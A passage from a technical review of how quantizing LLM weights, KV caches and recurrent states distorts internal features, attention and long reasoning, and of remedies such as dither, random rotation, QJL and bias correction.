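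Zhou and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of the error with the 50 main directions of the original activations. On a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space, the alignment was about 0.3 at four bits and 0.8 at two bits. They conclude that the four-bit error resembles random noise, while the two-bit error interferes directly with the signal.

Both conclusions need qualification. Two random sets of 50 directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.01, so even the four-bit error is far from independent of the signal. At two bits, the high alignment may result from the collapse. If the quantized activation x̂ has become unrelated to x, then e = x − x̂ contains all of x and must align with it.

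### Neurons and the weights worth keeping

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead and salient neurons in several models of up to 7 billion parameters, quantized to eight and four bits with the bitsandbytes library. The number of dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, their share rose from 23.35 to 23.43 percent at four bits. The number of salient neurons, those with high attribution scores, rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4 percent, and Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change that would discourage quantization.

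After quantization, a model could have as many dead or salient neurons as before even if every neuron's role had changed. The overlap that Zhou and colleagues measured is more informative than these counts because it tracks individual neurons.

Xiao and colleagues used ideas from circuit analysis to choose which weights to leave unrounded. Their method, Task-Circuit Quantization, scores each weight by multiplying the magnitudes of the weight, the change that rounding would make to it, and the gradient of the task's loss with respect to it. The last two factors are attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations. The method keeps the highest-scoring weights, about 0.35 percent of the total, at 16 bits and quantizes the rest with GPTQ.

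Quantized with the new method to about two bits per weight, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It scored 35 percent with the best competing method and 27 percent with plain GPTQ. At 3.1 bits, the new method raised the score to 63 percent, compared with 67 percent for the unquantized model.

These results show that a small set of weights matters a lot for a task, but not that the task's circuit persists, because Xiao and colleagues define a circuit as a set of important weights and did not compare the model's internal computation before and after quantization. The protection is also partly specific to the chosen task. On the humanities part of MMLU, the two-bit model scored 48 percent when humanities questions determined which weights to keep, and 31 percent when Wikipedia text did.

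### What an auditor can infer

In eight-bit models, the studies generally found that the original mechanisms persist. Nearly all of Duan's latents survived, and the refusal direction barely moved. At four bits, only 12 percent of Duan's latents survived, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the main directions of the activations were more than 80 percent preserved. These results may not conflict, because Zhou and colleagues used a better quantizer and a more forgiving measure. Rotating features within the 50 main directions would leave that measure at 100 percent while changing the input to each latent. None of these studies traced an SAE circuit in both the full-precision and quantized versions of a model, so the evidence that circuits persist concerns tokens, layers and broad directions, not the connections between latents.

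An auditor can therefore use a full-precision analysis as a guide to where an eight-bit or well-made four-bit model performs a computation, but needs to measure the sizes of the effects again. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when a latent's coefficient exceeds 5. If quantization lowers all of that latent's coefficients by a fifth, the monitor will miss inputs on which the coefficient used to be between 5 and 6.25, even though the correlation between the old and new coefficients is still 1. For a two-bit model made with a common quantizer, the auditor should not assume that any of the original analysis applies.

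Average scores are weak evidence about particular inputs, since quantization harms some texts much more than others. The auditor can instead run the audited prompts through both the full-precision and quantized models and compare their latents, predictions and responses to interventions. Because the weight error is fixed, these comparisons also hold for the deployed model on those prompts, provided that it uses the same quantized weights and no further compression, such as a quantized KV cache. A copy quantized with a different text sample has a different Ŵ and needs its own test.

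## How quantized caches bias attention and long reasoning

Quantizing the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, creates new errors for every text, whereas the errors from weight quantization are set before the model processes any text. Once the model stores a rounded key, the same error affects every later token that attends to that key. Those tokens produce their own keys and values, which carry part of the error forward.

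### From stored keys to attention weights

For each new token, an attention head computes a query vector q and compares it with the stored key kᵢ of every earlier token. The score of key i is q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key, often 128. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

In softmax attention, a key's unnormalized weight is the exponential of its score with the query. The head's output is the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by its normalized weight. Errors in the values therefore enter the output linearly, and independent errors largely cancel when attention spreads over many tokens. Errors in the keys affect the output nonlinearly because they pass through the exponential first.

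If the cache returns kᵢ − eᵢ instead of kᵢ, the score changes by −q·eᵢ/√d. With a deterministic quantizer, this shift is the same whenever the same query is compared with the same key. Each key has its own error, so the shifts change how attention divides between keys. D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, points out that a shift common to all keys would cancel, because it would multiply the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor.

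Signal-correlated error flattens attention, and the best match loses the most weight. If one key has a score of 6 and a hundred others have a score of 0, the matching key gets a weight of 0.80. The quantizers that minimize squared error for Gaussian entries shrink scores on average to 0.991 of their value at four bits, 0.883 at two bits and 0.637 at one bit. This shrinkage alone lowers the matching key's weight to 0.79, 0.67 and 0.31.

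### Why independent noise also biases attention

Making the error independent of the key removes this shrinkage but leaves another bias. Suppose the noise raises or lowers a score by 0.5 with equal probability. The unnormalized weight is then multiplied by 1.65 or by 0.61, which averages 1.13. The average weight is too high even though the average score is correct, because the exponential function is convex and so rises more for an increase in the score than it falls for an equal decrease.

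For Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average multiplier is exactly exp(s²/2), which is 1.13 at s = 0.5 and 1.65 at s = 1. Summing over more keys does not reduce this bias, since the sum is inflated by the same factor as the individual weights. Subtractive dither does not remove it either, because making the error independent of the signal guarantees correct averages only for linear functions, and the softmax is not linear.

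The inflation matters only if it differs between keys. D'Alberto notes that if every key has the same noise variance, the factor exp(s²/2) cancels between the numerator and denominator. It does not cancel if the variance is related to the score, for example when the keys that attract the most attention also have the coarsest steps. The cancellation also assumes that attention spreads over enough keys to keep the denominator nearly constant. If one key has noise with s = 0.5 and the others are exact, a weight of 0.05 on the noisy key rises to about 0.055 on average, but a weight of 0.80 falls to about 0.79, because a weight near 1 can rise less than it can fall.

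Removing the fixed shift can therefore do more harm than good. QJL, the one-bit correction that makes inner products correct on average, adds variance to every score. In D'Alberto's simulations, using one of the available bits per number for QJL on the keys increased the KL divergence between exact and quantized attention weights at every bit budget and for every distribution of keys. At four bits, the divergence was 2.25 times as large as without QJL. D'Alberto considers the correction useful for values, which enter the output linearly.

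### Attention taken from unquantized tokens

The bias is largest when quantized and exact keys are in the same softmax. *Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (Tuncer, Becker and Pfeil, 2026) studied this in models that generate video in chunks of several frames. Tokens in the current chunk attend to that chunk's full-precision keys and to the quantized keys of earlier chunks in the same softmax.

Tuncer and colleagues model the error in each entry of a cached key as independent uniform noise one quantization step wide. The noise in the score then has mean zero and variance

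s² = (1/12d) Σ q_c² Δ_c²,

where the sum runs over the entries c of the query q, and Δ_c is the step for that entry of the key. The cached keys' total unnormalized weight grows on average while that of the current chunk stays the same, so attention moves to the cache. If the two groups should share attention equally, the cached keys receive 53 percent at s = 0.5 and 62 percent at s = 1.

The correction subtracts the logarithm of the average multiplier from each cached score before the softmax. For small noise, this logarithm is about s²/2, whatever the shape of the noise. Computing it requires only the query and the step sizes already stored in the cache. On MAGI-1, one of the video models, the correction made generation about 5 percent slower.

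The table gives scores on VBench, a benchmark that rates generated videos from 0 to 100, with keys and values quantized to two bits. "Rotated" means the quantizer first applied a random rotation.

| Model and quantizer | Full precision | Two bits | Two bits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, plain rounding | 78.27 | 76.67 | 77.86 |
| MAGI-1, rotated | 78.27 | 70.24 | 78.02 |
| SkyReels-V2, plain rounding | 78.89 | 68.83 | 80.04 |
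| SkyReels-V2, rotated | 78.89 | 71.44 | 78.58 |

Measurements inside MAGI-1 support the explanation. At two bits, the cached tokens received clearly too much attention, and after the correction they received slightly too little. At four bits, the excess was small even without the correction. The formula predicts this, because four bits divide the same range into 15 steps instead of 3, which makes s² 25 times smaller.

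Signal correlation probably contributes little to the rotated results. In these tests, each group of 32 key entries shares one step size. If rotation makes the entries roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they span about 4σ, so the four levels are about 1.4σ apart. At that step size, the formula for rounding a Gaussian signal gives an error-signal correlation below 0.001. The error is large and still misdirects attention, although it is nearly uncorrelated with the keys.

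However, the correction does not always restore the original computation. With plain rounding on SkyReels-V2, the corrected videos scored higher than the full-precision videos, but they were no closer to the full-precision videos in PSNR, a measure of pixel-level similarity, than the uncorrected videos were.

Tuncer and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each long prompt, a quantized beginning competed for attention with a more recent block of 128 to 8,192 tokens kept at full precision. Two-bit quantization generally raised next-token loss, and the correction lowered it. In some settings the corrected loss was below that of the unquantized model, so part of the gain must come from directing more attention to the recent block rather than from undoing the error.

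When a language model generates text one token at a time, the newest token may be the only unquantized one, and Tuncer and colleagues expect less benefit in that case. But many cache quantizers keep the first few tokens and the most recent ones at 16 bits, so those exact keys compete with quantized ones for attention. The language-model test did not cover this arrangement.

### Which heads and models are sensitive

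Experiments on language models consistently show that keys need more precision than values. *KVTuner* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of Llama 3 8B at 10.0 with eight-bit keys and two-bit values, almost the same as with eight bits for both, but at 31.9 with two-bit keys and eight-bit values. *KV Cache Quantization for Diffusion Language Models* (Tai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues for protecting keys in models that fill in masked text over several passes, because a key error changes how much attention a head gives each token, whereas a value error changes only the information the head reads from that token.

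Sources disagree about which attention heads quantization harms most. Li and colleagues found the largest errors in retrieval heads, which search the whole text for relevant tokens, and argue that only heads with concentrated attention are reliably robust. *SpectrumKV* (2026) argues that concentrated attention amplifies errors in the dominant keys.

Both claims seem too general, given the softmax formula. A small shift δ in one key's score changes its weight w by about w(1 − w)δ, which is largest at w = 0.5 and small when w is near 0 or 1. Lowering the score by 0.5 reduces a weight of 0.99 to 0.984, but a weight of 0.50 to 0.38. So among heads that count as concentrated, one that always puts nearly all its attention on one token is robust, while one that splits its attention between two similar keys is fragile.

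Models differ even more than heads do. Li and colleagues tested three models on math problems from GSM8K using KIVI, a common cache quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six ways of prompting.

| Bits per cached number | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.4 | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| 8 | 80.3 | 62.8 | 77.5 |
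| 4 | 80.1 | 63.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

Four-bit quantization didn't lower the scores of two of the models, but the third model's score collapsed. Li and colleagues found that the same layers were sensitive on every prompt they tried, so engineers can identify these layers in advance and give their keys more bits. With bits allocated this way, at an average of about six per number, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.2 percent.

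### How an early error reaches later tokens

Cache errors accumulate across layers and across tokens. Within one token's computation, errors pass from layer to layer, as they do with quantized weights, so the keys and values in later layers are slightly wrong even before rounding. Each new token also reads the cache left by earlier tokens, so their errors affect the entries it adds.

In *KVarN*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) separated this accumulation from ordinary rounding error. In the usual test, the cache is quantized only after the model has processed the whole text with exact keys and values. Muller and colleagues instead divided the text into blocks and quantized the cache after each one, so the model computed later blocks from an already quantized cache. This produced larger error in Qwen3-4B's attention outputs, and KIVI fell further behind their own method as the text got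 longer. Both tests used the same text, so differences in wording cannot explain the difference in error.

In real generation the words change too, because a model picks each token from a probability distribution, and a tiny error can change the choice when two candidates are nearly tied. The new token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Li and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, in which 4 of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 4 take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. With a four-bit cache, Llama 2 13B correctly answered that 60 percent take hip-hop, as it had with 16 bits. With a two-bit cache, it wrote nearly the same first three sentences but then used a plus sign instead of a minus sign, calculated 20 + 4 + 4 = 28 and answered 14 percent.

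Such divergence is common and often harmless. According to *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026), even 16-bit rounding makes generation with a cache diverge from generation without one. In *WitCert* (2026), Wei, Liu and colleagues stored the cache of Qwen2.5-7B at eight bits with subtractive dither. Within 64 generated tokens, 62.9 percent of the texts diverged from the 16-bit version, typically at around the 22nd token.

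Dither makes a stored error independent of the key, but Wei and colleagues point out that later queries depend on tokens and activations that stored errors have already influenced. The error is then no longer independent of the query that reads it, so guarantees that assume a fixed query do not strictly apply. In 1,000 runs with this dependence, though, the change in attention never exceeded the limit they had calculated for fixed queries.

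### Errors in the length of a key

Muller and colleagues also tested which cache errors do the most damage. In Qwen3-4B, restoring the 5 percent of cache entries with the largest errors to high precision reduced the KL divergence of the model's predictions more than restoring the other 95 percent did, even though the other 95 percent contained most of the squared error.

They then split the squared error of each key into a part due to its length and a part due to its direction:

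‖k − k̂‖² = (‖k‖ − ‖k̂‖)² + 2‖k‖‖k̂‖(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between k and k̂. For the largest errors, the length part dominated. A key whose length is wrong has an error along the key itself, and this affects every query. If k̂ is 1.2 times k, a score of 5 becomes 6 and the unnormalized weight grows by a factor of 2.7.

This is the closest research on caches comes to linking harm to signal-correlated error, but the link is incomplete. An error can lie along its own key without correlating with the signal over the whole cache, because some keys may come out too long and others too short. Muller and colleagues also used size, not direction, to choose which errors to restore.

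Their quantizer, KVarN, rotates the keys and values, rescales each block so all its tokens and channels have equal variance, and stores the scales at high precision. The table compares it with KIVI and with rotation alone, all at about 2.3 bits per number. AIME24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs, and the Phi-4 model is the version trained for reasoning.

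| Cache | Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Phi-4, AIME24 | Phi-4, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 61.1 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 84.9 |
| KIVI | 55.5 | 77.8 | 57.8 | 74.4 |
| Rotation only | 56.7 | 78.9 | 58.9 | 77.0 |
| KVarN | 60.0 | 79.2 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

The AIME24 differences are uncertain, since KIVI's score on Qwen3-4B had a standard deviation of 6.9 points between runs. The MATH-500 result for Phi-4 is much clearer. But KVarN reduces the total error as well as the length errors, so its success does not prove that correcting the lengths caused the improvement.

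### Harder problems and longer answers

Most measurements of quantized reasoning models were made with quantized weights rather than quantized caches, but they show how compression error of any kind affects long answers. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) quantized the weights of Qwen3-4B and always chose the most likely next token, to remove random variation from sampling. The table includes HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge that needs little reasoning. The last column shows how much the length of the model's written reasoning changed, on average, over six reasoning benchmarks.

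| Weights | GSM8K | AIME25 | HellaSwag | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 94 | 76.7 | 50 | – |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 95 | 73.3 | 49 | +12% |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 91 | 50.0 | 51 | +43% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 92 | 63.3 | 49 | +49% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 89 | 20.0 | 48 | +276% |

Quantization barely lowers scores on the easy test but clearly lowers them on competition problems. Larger models lose less accuracy. With three-bit AWQ, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 86.7 to 73.3 on AIME25, and its reasoning became 33 percent longer. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also reports larger losses on harder problems within MATH-500. A 14-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights, activations and cache performed about as well as the original overall but lost more than two points on the hardest of five levels. In that study, only small models at low precision wrote longer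 answers.

Harder problems also require longer reasoning, which gives errors more chances to matter. At 16 bits, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 1,139 tokens of reasoning per GSM8K problem and 21,307 per AIME25 problem. If quantization added the same small risk of a fatal mistake at every token, the drop that three-bit AWQ causes on GSM8K would predict an AIME25 score of 28 percent, not far from the measured 20. For HQQ, another three-bit method, the same calculation predicts 63 percent, but the measured score was 27. These estimates are rough because they use only 100 GSM8K and 30 AIME25 questions, but length alone does not seem to explain the losses.

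*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined the extra text that quantized models produce. Three-bit AWQ reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's MATH-500 score from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and lengthened its average answer from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The quantized model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 failures, compared with 19 of 72 for the original model.

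The quantized model's next-token predictions differed most from the original model's at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and least at mathematical symbols. The difference, measured by KL divergence, rose with the original model's uncertainty about the next token (rank correlation 0.92).

Errors of any kind would produce much of this concentration at uncertain words, so it does not show that the error depends on the signal in any special way. The output probabilities come from a softmax, so the argument about attention weights applies to them too. If an error changes the difference between two tokens' logits by a small amount δ, the KL divergence is about ½p(1 − p)δ², where p is the probability of one of them. The same δ therefore produces about 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

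Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the logits of 50 hesitation words by a constant. This shortened answers by 12 to 23 percent on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. Part of the loss evidently occurs because the model fails to stop, not because it can't solve the problem.

### Separating correlation from the size of the error

The benchmark studies by Lian and colleagues and Lotfi and colleagues show that quantization causes the losses, but they don't show that signal correlation does, because lowering the precision both enlarges the error and changes how it depends on the signal. Tuncer and colleagues' correction more directly isolates one cause, the variance of the score noise, but this variance would bias attention even if the error were uncorrelated with the signal.

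In some newer language models, known as hybrid models, most layers replace the growing cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size matrix that the model updates at every token. The quantizer rounds a cached key only once, but it rounds the state again after every update, so earlier rounding errors carry into later updates.

Recurrent states tolerate much less rounding than caches do. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu et al., 2026) applied plain rounding to the state of Qwen3.8-27B. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks with long answers fell from 80.6 percent to 71.9 at eight bits, 45.0 at six and 12.7 at four. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) compared the effects of quantizing the cache and the state in Qwen3.5-4B. A four-bit cache lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 60.0 percent to 59.5, while an eight-bit state lowered it to 34.5.

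Deterministic rounding can systematically erase small updates to the state. Suppose an entry is 1.00, the quantization step is 0.1, and each token should add 0.03. Rounding returns the entry to 1.00 every time, so after ten tokens the stored value is still 1.00 when it should be 1.30. If the rounding error averaged zero for each fixed signal, the entry would grow by 0.03 per token on average.

Shin tested error feedback, which stores the part lost to rounding in a separate full-precision residual and adds it back before the next rounding. The model still reads a state rounded to eight bits, so each reading contains an error of about the usual size, but accuracy returned to 60.0 percent. The harm therefore came from errors carried from one update to the next rather than from the rounding in any single reading. Losing small updates is one way errors can accumulate, but error feedback also prevents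 every other kind of accumulation, so the result does not establish that lost updates were the cause.

The rounding error's dependence on the signal can also protect the state. Shin points out that rounding a number already on a quantization level changes nothing, while independent noise would add a new error at every token. A control experiment with noise of matched size showed that this property keeps the accumulated error far below the theoretical worst case.

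The test suggested earlier for SAE errors would also serve as a control for KV caches. Each key would get the rescaled error of an unrelated key, and the model would then work through long problems. No one appears to have published this experiment for KV caches.

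## Dither, random rotation and other remedies in neural networks

Subtractive dither makes error independent of the signal, but only if the quantizer has a regular grid and the decoder can subtract exactly the noise that was added. A quantized KV cache can meet both requirements. A sparse autoencoder has no such grid, so its error needs different remedies.

### Subtractive dither on a KV cache

Domb, Sackstein and Solberg (2026), in *HyperQuant*, compress a model's weights and KV cache without using any sample text. They offer dither as an option for the cache. To store a key or value vector x with n entries, their method takes these steps:

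1. It mixes the entries with a randomized Hadamard transform, which flips random signs and then takes fixed sums and differences. This is a fast substitute for a random rotation.
2. It can then apply a second random rotation, R.
3. It stores the vector's length and rescales the vector to a length of α√n, where α sets the precision.
4. It can add a dither v to each block of eight entries, drawn uniformly from the cell around the origin of an eight-dimensional lattice called E₈.
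5. It rounds each block to the nearest lattice point and gives the most common coordinates the shortest codes.

The decoder subtracts the same v, restores the original length and undoes the rotation R.

Domb and colleagues prove that the decoded vector x̂ is an unbiased estimate of every stored vector x. Let s be the rotated and rescaled vector. By the crypto lemma, the error in s is uniform over the lattice cell whatever s is, so it averages to zero. The decoder multiplies by a matrix that depends on x but not on the dither, so the average error remains zero. Therefore E[x̂ | x] = x, and for any fixed query q, q·x̂ averages to q·x.

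The final error has zero mean given x but is no longer independent of x, because restoring the vector's length scales the error by the same factor. A key twice as long has an error twice as large, so its attention scores are noisier. The softmax biases noisy scores upward, and this bias does not cancel between long and short keys.

The proof requires dither that is exactly uniform over the cell. Domb and colleagues generate their dither by drawing a random point from a cube of side 4 and subtracting the nearest lattice point. For E₈, the result is exactly uniform, although they describe it as only approximately so. In their scaling, adding 4 to any coordinate of a lattice point gives another lattice point, so the cube covers every position within a cell equally often.

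### Why a frozen rotation is not enough

Many cache quantizers use a random rotation without dither. Engineers usually draw the rotation once per layer and then keep it. With the rotation fixed at S₀, the error is

e = x − S₀ᵀQ(S₀x),

which x determines completely. Storing the same vector a thousand times gives the same error a thousand times, whereas fresh dither would give a thousand different errors that average to about zero.

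Domb and colleagues warn that a common test can hide this bias. The test averages q·e over many random queries and vectors. If the queries average to zero and are unrelated to the vectors, this average is close to zero for any quantizer, with or without rotation.

Even drawing a new rotation every time would not always remove the bias. By symmetry, the average reconstruction is a multiple of x, but that multiple need not be 1. It is 2/π for the one-bit quantizer that minimizes squared error.

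Rotation is good at spreading out large entries. In the earlier example of a vector with one entry at 20σ, four-bit rounding left the other entries with a mean squared error of 0.55σ². If the vector has 128 entries, rotation gives them all a standard deviation of about 2.03σ. Sixteen levels covering four of these standard deviations on each side are then 1.08σ apart, and the mean squared error is about 0.10σ². With a step this small, the error is also almost uncorrelated with the rotated entries, which are nearly Gaussian.

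### What dither and rotation changed in practice

Domb and colleagues leave dither off by default and recommend it only to users who need strict unbiasedness. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the perplexities of all six combinations of rotation and dither were within 0.04 of one another at 2.5 bits per number or more, but differed more between 1.7 and 2.5 bits. The table gives perplexity at two bits, with the weights at full precision. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 7.161.

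| Second rotation | Without dither | With dither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.089 | 9.622 |
| Random sign flips | 9.896 | 9.706 |
| Full random rotation | 9.557 | 9.685 |

Rotation alone gives the best result, and Domb and colleagues emphasize that it beats plain rounding by about 0.5. But it beats dither alone by only 0.065, so dither removes most of the same loss. Adding dither to a full rotation makes the result slightly worse. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the table has no error bars and Domb and colleagues repeated an experiment with four random Hadamard transforms only at three and four bits.

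The advantage of rotation also did not carry over to another model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M at two bits, with the latest 32 tokens kept exact, perplexity rose by 7.4 percent without the second rotation and by 14.7 percent with it. The comparison did not include dither.

Dither adds so little partly because the average correlation was already tiny. The error at two bits has about 9 percent of the signal's variance by the paper's rate formula, which is what plain rounding with a step of about σ would give. On Gaussian entries, the correlation between that rounding error and the signal is below one in a million. Dither still removes the bias for each vector, but a model that sums over many entries and tokens evidently gains little from this.

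Dither seemed to matter more when Domb and colleagues converted the decoded cache and weights to 4-bit number formats that recent NVIDIA chips can multiply directly. In the NVFP4 format, dither lowered perplexity from 9.29 to 9.24. In the coarser MXFP4 format, their table shows a drop from about 18 to 13.61, but their text reports an improvement of only 0.33. The conversion rounds the values a second time, after the decoder has subtracted the dither, so the proof of unbiasedness does not cover these results.

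At four bits, the whole method makes the cache 3.79 times smaller but slows generation from 51.8 to 10.8 tokens per second. Most of the delay comes from decoding the variable-length codes and undoing the rotation. A working cache with dither would also have to regenerate the same noise each time it decoded a vector. Domb and colleagues avoided this in their quality tests by keeping the decoded vectors in memory.

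### Unbiased inner products from one bit

The one-bit method introduced in *QJL* (2024) gives unbiased estimates of inner products without subtracting any noise. It applies the same random Gaussian matrix to the key and the query but reduces only the key to signs. *Fast Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Korakitis and Nakos, 2026) explains that reducing both vectors to signs would give an unbiased estimate of the angle between them. But the inner product depends on the cosine of that angle, and taking the cosine of a noisy estimate introduces a bias. *QJL* reports that a cache with three bits per number takes up less than a fifth of the usual memory with no loss of accuracy.

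TurboQuant extends the idea to b bits. Zandieh and colleagues first quantize the vector to b − 1 bits with the levels that minimize squared error. They then apply QJL to the remaining error r and store the length of r. The first reconstruction is biased, but the QJL estimate of r is correct on average for any given first reconstruction, so the sum of the two is also correct on average.

The correction adds variance. For a vector x of length 1 with d entries, the variance of the estimated inner product with y is at most

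(π/2d)·‖r‖²·‖y‖².

At four bits, the three-bit first stage leaves an average ‖r‖² of about 0.035, whereas using all four bits to minimize squared error would leave 0.0095. For keys with 128 entries at two bits, the unbiased version has the smaller mean squared error only if the cosine similarity between query and key exceeds about 0.5. At three or four bits, the biased version is more accurate at every similarity. Zandieh and colleagues saw the same pattern in tests on text embeddings with 1,536 entries, where the unbiased version did better at low bit widths and the biased version at higher ones.

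For language models, the biased version seems better on balance, even at low precision. Domb and colleagues cite measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M from the paper on OCTOPUS, a rival cache quantizer. The table shows how much each version of TurboQuant raised perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Nominal bits | Minimizing squared error | Unbiased inner products |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +3.1% | +8.0% |
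| 3 | +8.6% | +50.4% |
| 2 | +63.0% | +772.0% |

This agrees with D'Alberto's simulations of QJL on keys, since the softmax turns the extra variance into a new bias.

An unbiased method can have less error than this. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* compares QJL with the unbiased version of EDEN, which keeps the ordinary levels and multiplies each reconstruction by a constant. At one bit, the mean squared error is 0.571 of the vector's squared length for EDEN and 1.57 for QJL. EDEN with two bits is more accurate than unbiased TurboQuant with three.

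EDEN sets the constant separately for each vector so that x·x̂ equals ‖x‖² exactly. The error is then perpendicular to x, so the reconstruction neither shrinks nor stretches x along its own direction. This holds for every rotation, including a frozen one. The error still depends on x, and with a frozen rotation the error's inner product with other directions need not average to zero.

Both kinds of guarantee assume a truly random rotation or a fully random Gaussian matrix, which takes about d² multiplications per vector. Most implementations use the much faster randomized Hadamard transform instead, and the guarantees can then fail. Suppose x has a first entry of 1, a second entry of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere. After the transform, every entry equals (±1 ± 0.5)/√d. Its sign depends only on the ±1, so the one-bit code contains no information about the second entry of x, whatever random signs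 the transform uses. A query along that entry always gets a score of zero. Such vectors are rare in practice, and *A Note on TurboQuant* reports that results with the fast transform are nearly unbiased on ordinary inputs.

Korakitis and Nakos restore exact unbiasedness by using Gaussian numbers in one of two successive Hadamard transforms. In one version, they also add fresh Gaussian noise to each transformed key before taking the signs, without subtracting it afterwards. The noise controls the variance. Without it, a small change in the shared Gaussian numbers can flip many signs at once, and the noise smooths these jumps enough for them to prove an error bound. The result is unbiased only on average over both the noise and the shared transform, so freezing the transform brings back a bias for individual keys. Their results are theoretical, and they do not test the method on a language model.

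### Stochastic rounding during training

Stochastic rounding is better suited to training, because training updates the same weights many times and ordinary rounding can erase small updates, just as it does for a recurrent state. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so ordinary rounding returns a weight of 1 to 1 after every update of 0.001. With stochastic rounding, 100 such updates raise the weight by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026.

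With random rounding, the errors partly cancel across updates because each update uses a new random draw. Weights that are rounded once and stored don't get this benefit. Error feedback also preserves small updates and adds no noise, but it needs memory to store the part lost to rounding. In Shin's experiments, it restored the accuracy of quantized recurrent states.

### Is bias in quantized weights harmless?

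Domb and colleagues leave weights undithered because they consider bias in them harmless. They say that "surrounding affine parameters" (the scales and offsets of nearby layers) absorb it and that it disappears from the linearity theorem. The first reason does not fit their method, which rounds the weights without adjusting any other parameters to compensate.

The second reason depends on a condition. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, start from the change in perplexity when quantization changes the weights by a small amount δ:

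change in perplexity ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of perplexity with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the curvature given by H is the same in every direction within a layer, the second term depends only on the squared error in each layer. The first term averages to zero if the quantizer is unbiased. For a biased quantizer, Malinovskii and colleagues assume that the weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, where g is zero, so the theorem does not prove that bias is harmless in general. In Duan's test, seven-bit rounding lowered Gemma's perplexity. The weights therefore cannot have been at a minimum for that text, because small changes at a minimum can only raise perplexity.

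The measurements on large language models nevertheless support the claim down to about three bits. Malinovskii and colleagues, who introduced the quantizer HIGGS, predicted the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B well from three to eight bits using squared error alone. Domb and colleagues likewise found that perplexity depended only on the ratio of signal to error in the weights, even when they compared their lattices with HIGGS. HIGGS uses levels that minimize squared error, so at three bits it shrinks the rotated weights by about 3 percent on average, whereas a fine lattice hardly shrinks them. If this shrinkage were especially harmful, HIGGS should have had a higher perplexity than the lattices at the same squared error.

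Rounding the weights W to Ŵ can cause another kind of bias, a shift of (Ŵ − W)E[x] in a layer's average output, where E[x] is the layer's average input. This shift can seriously reduce accuracy. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) removes it by subtracting it from the layer's bias parameter, a constant that the layer adds to its output. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes a case in which this correction raised accuracy from chance level to over 50 percent.

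*Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (Urban, 2026) compares several corrections on a small image classifier with about 20,000 weights. At full precision, the network correctly classifies 81.42 percent of test images. The table shows its accuracy with four-bit weights.

| Method | Data needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | None | 60.39% |
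| Bias correction | Average inputs to each layer | 75.29% |
| Kernel balancing | None | 77.80% |
| Kernel balancing and bias correction | Average inputs to each layer | 79.68% |
| GPTQ | 1,024 images | 80.66% |

Bias correction recovers most of the lost accuracy without changing any of the rounded weights. Kernel balancing takes each group of nine weights that the network applies to neighboring pixels and re-rounds some of them in the other direction until the group's errors add up to no more than half a step. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, so these errors nearly cancel in the output. Urban found that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 could do almost the same repair by reading the weights, without running any code, which gave an accuracy of 77.95 percent.

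Kernel balancing raises the squared error in the weights by moving some of them further from their original values, yet accuracy improves by 17 points. For this network, then, squared error is a poor guide to lost accuracy, and the pattern of the errors matters more.

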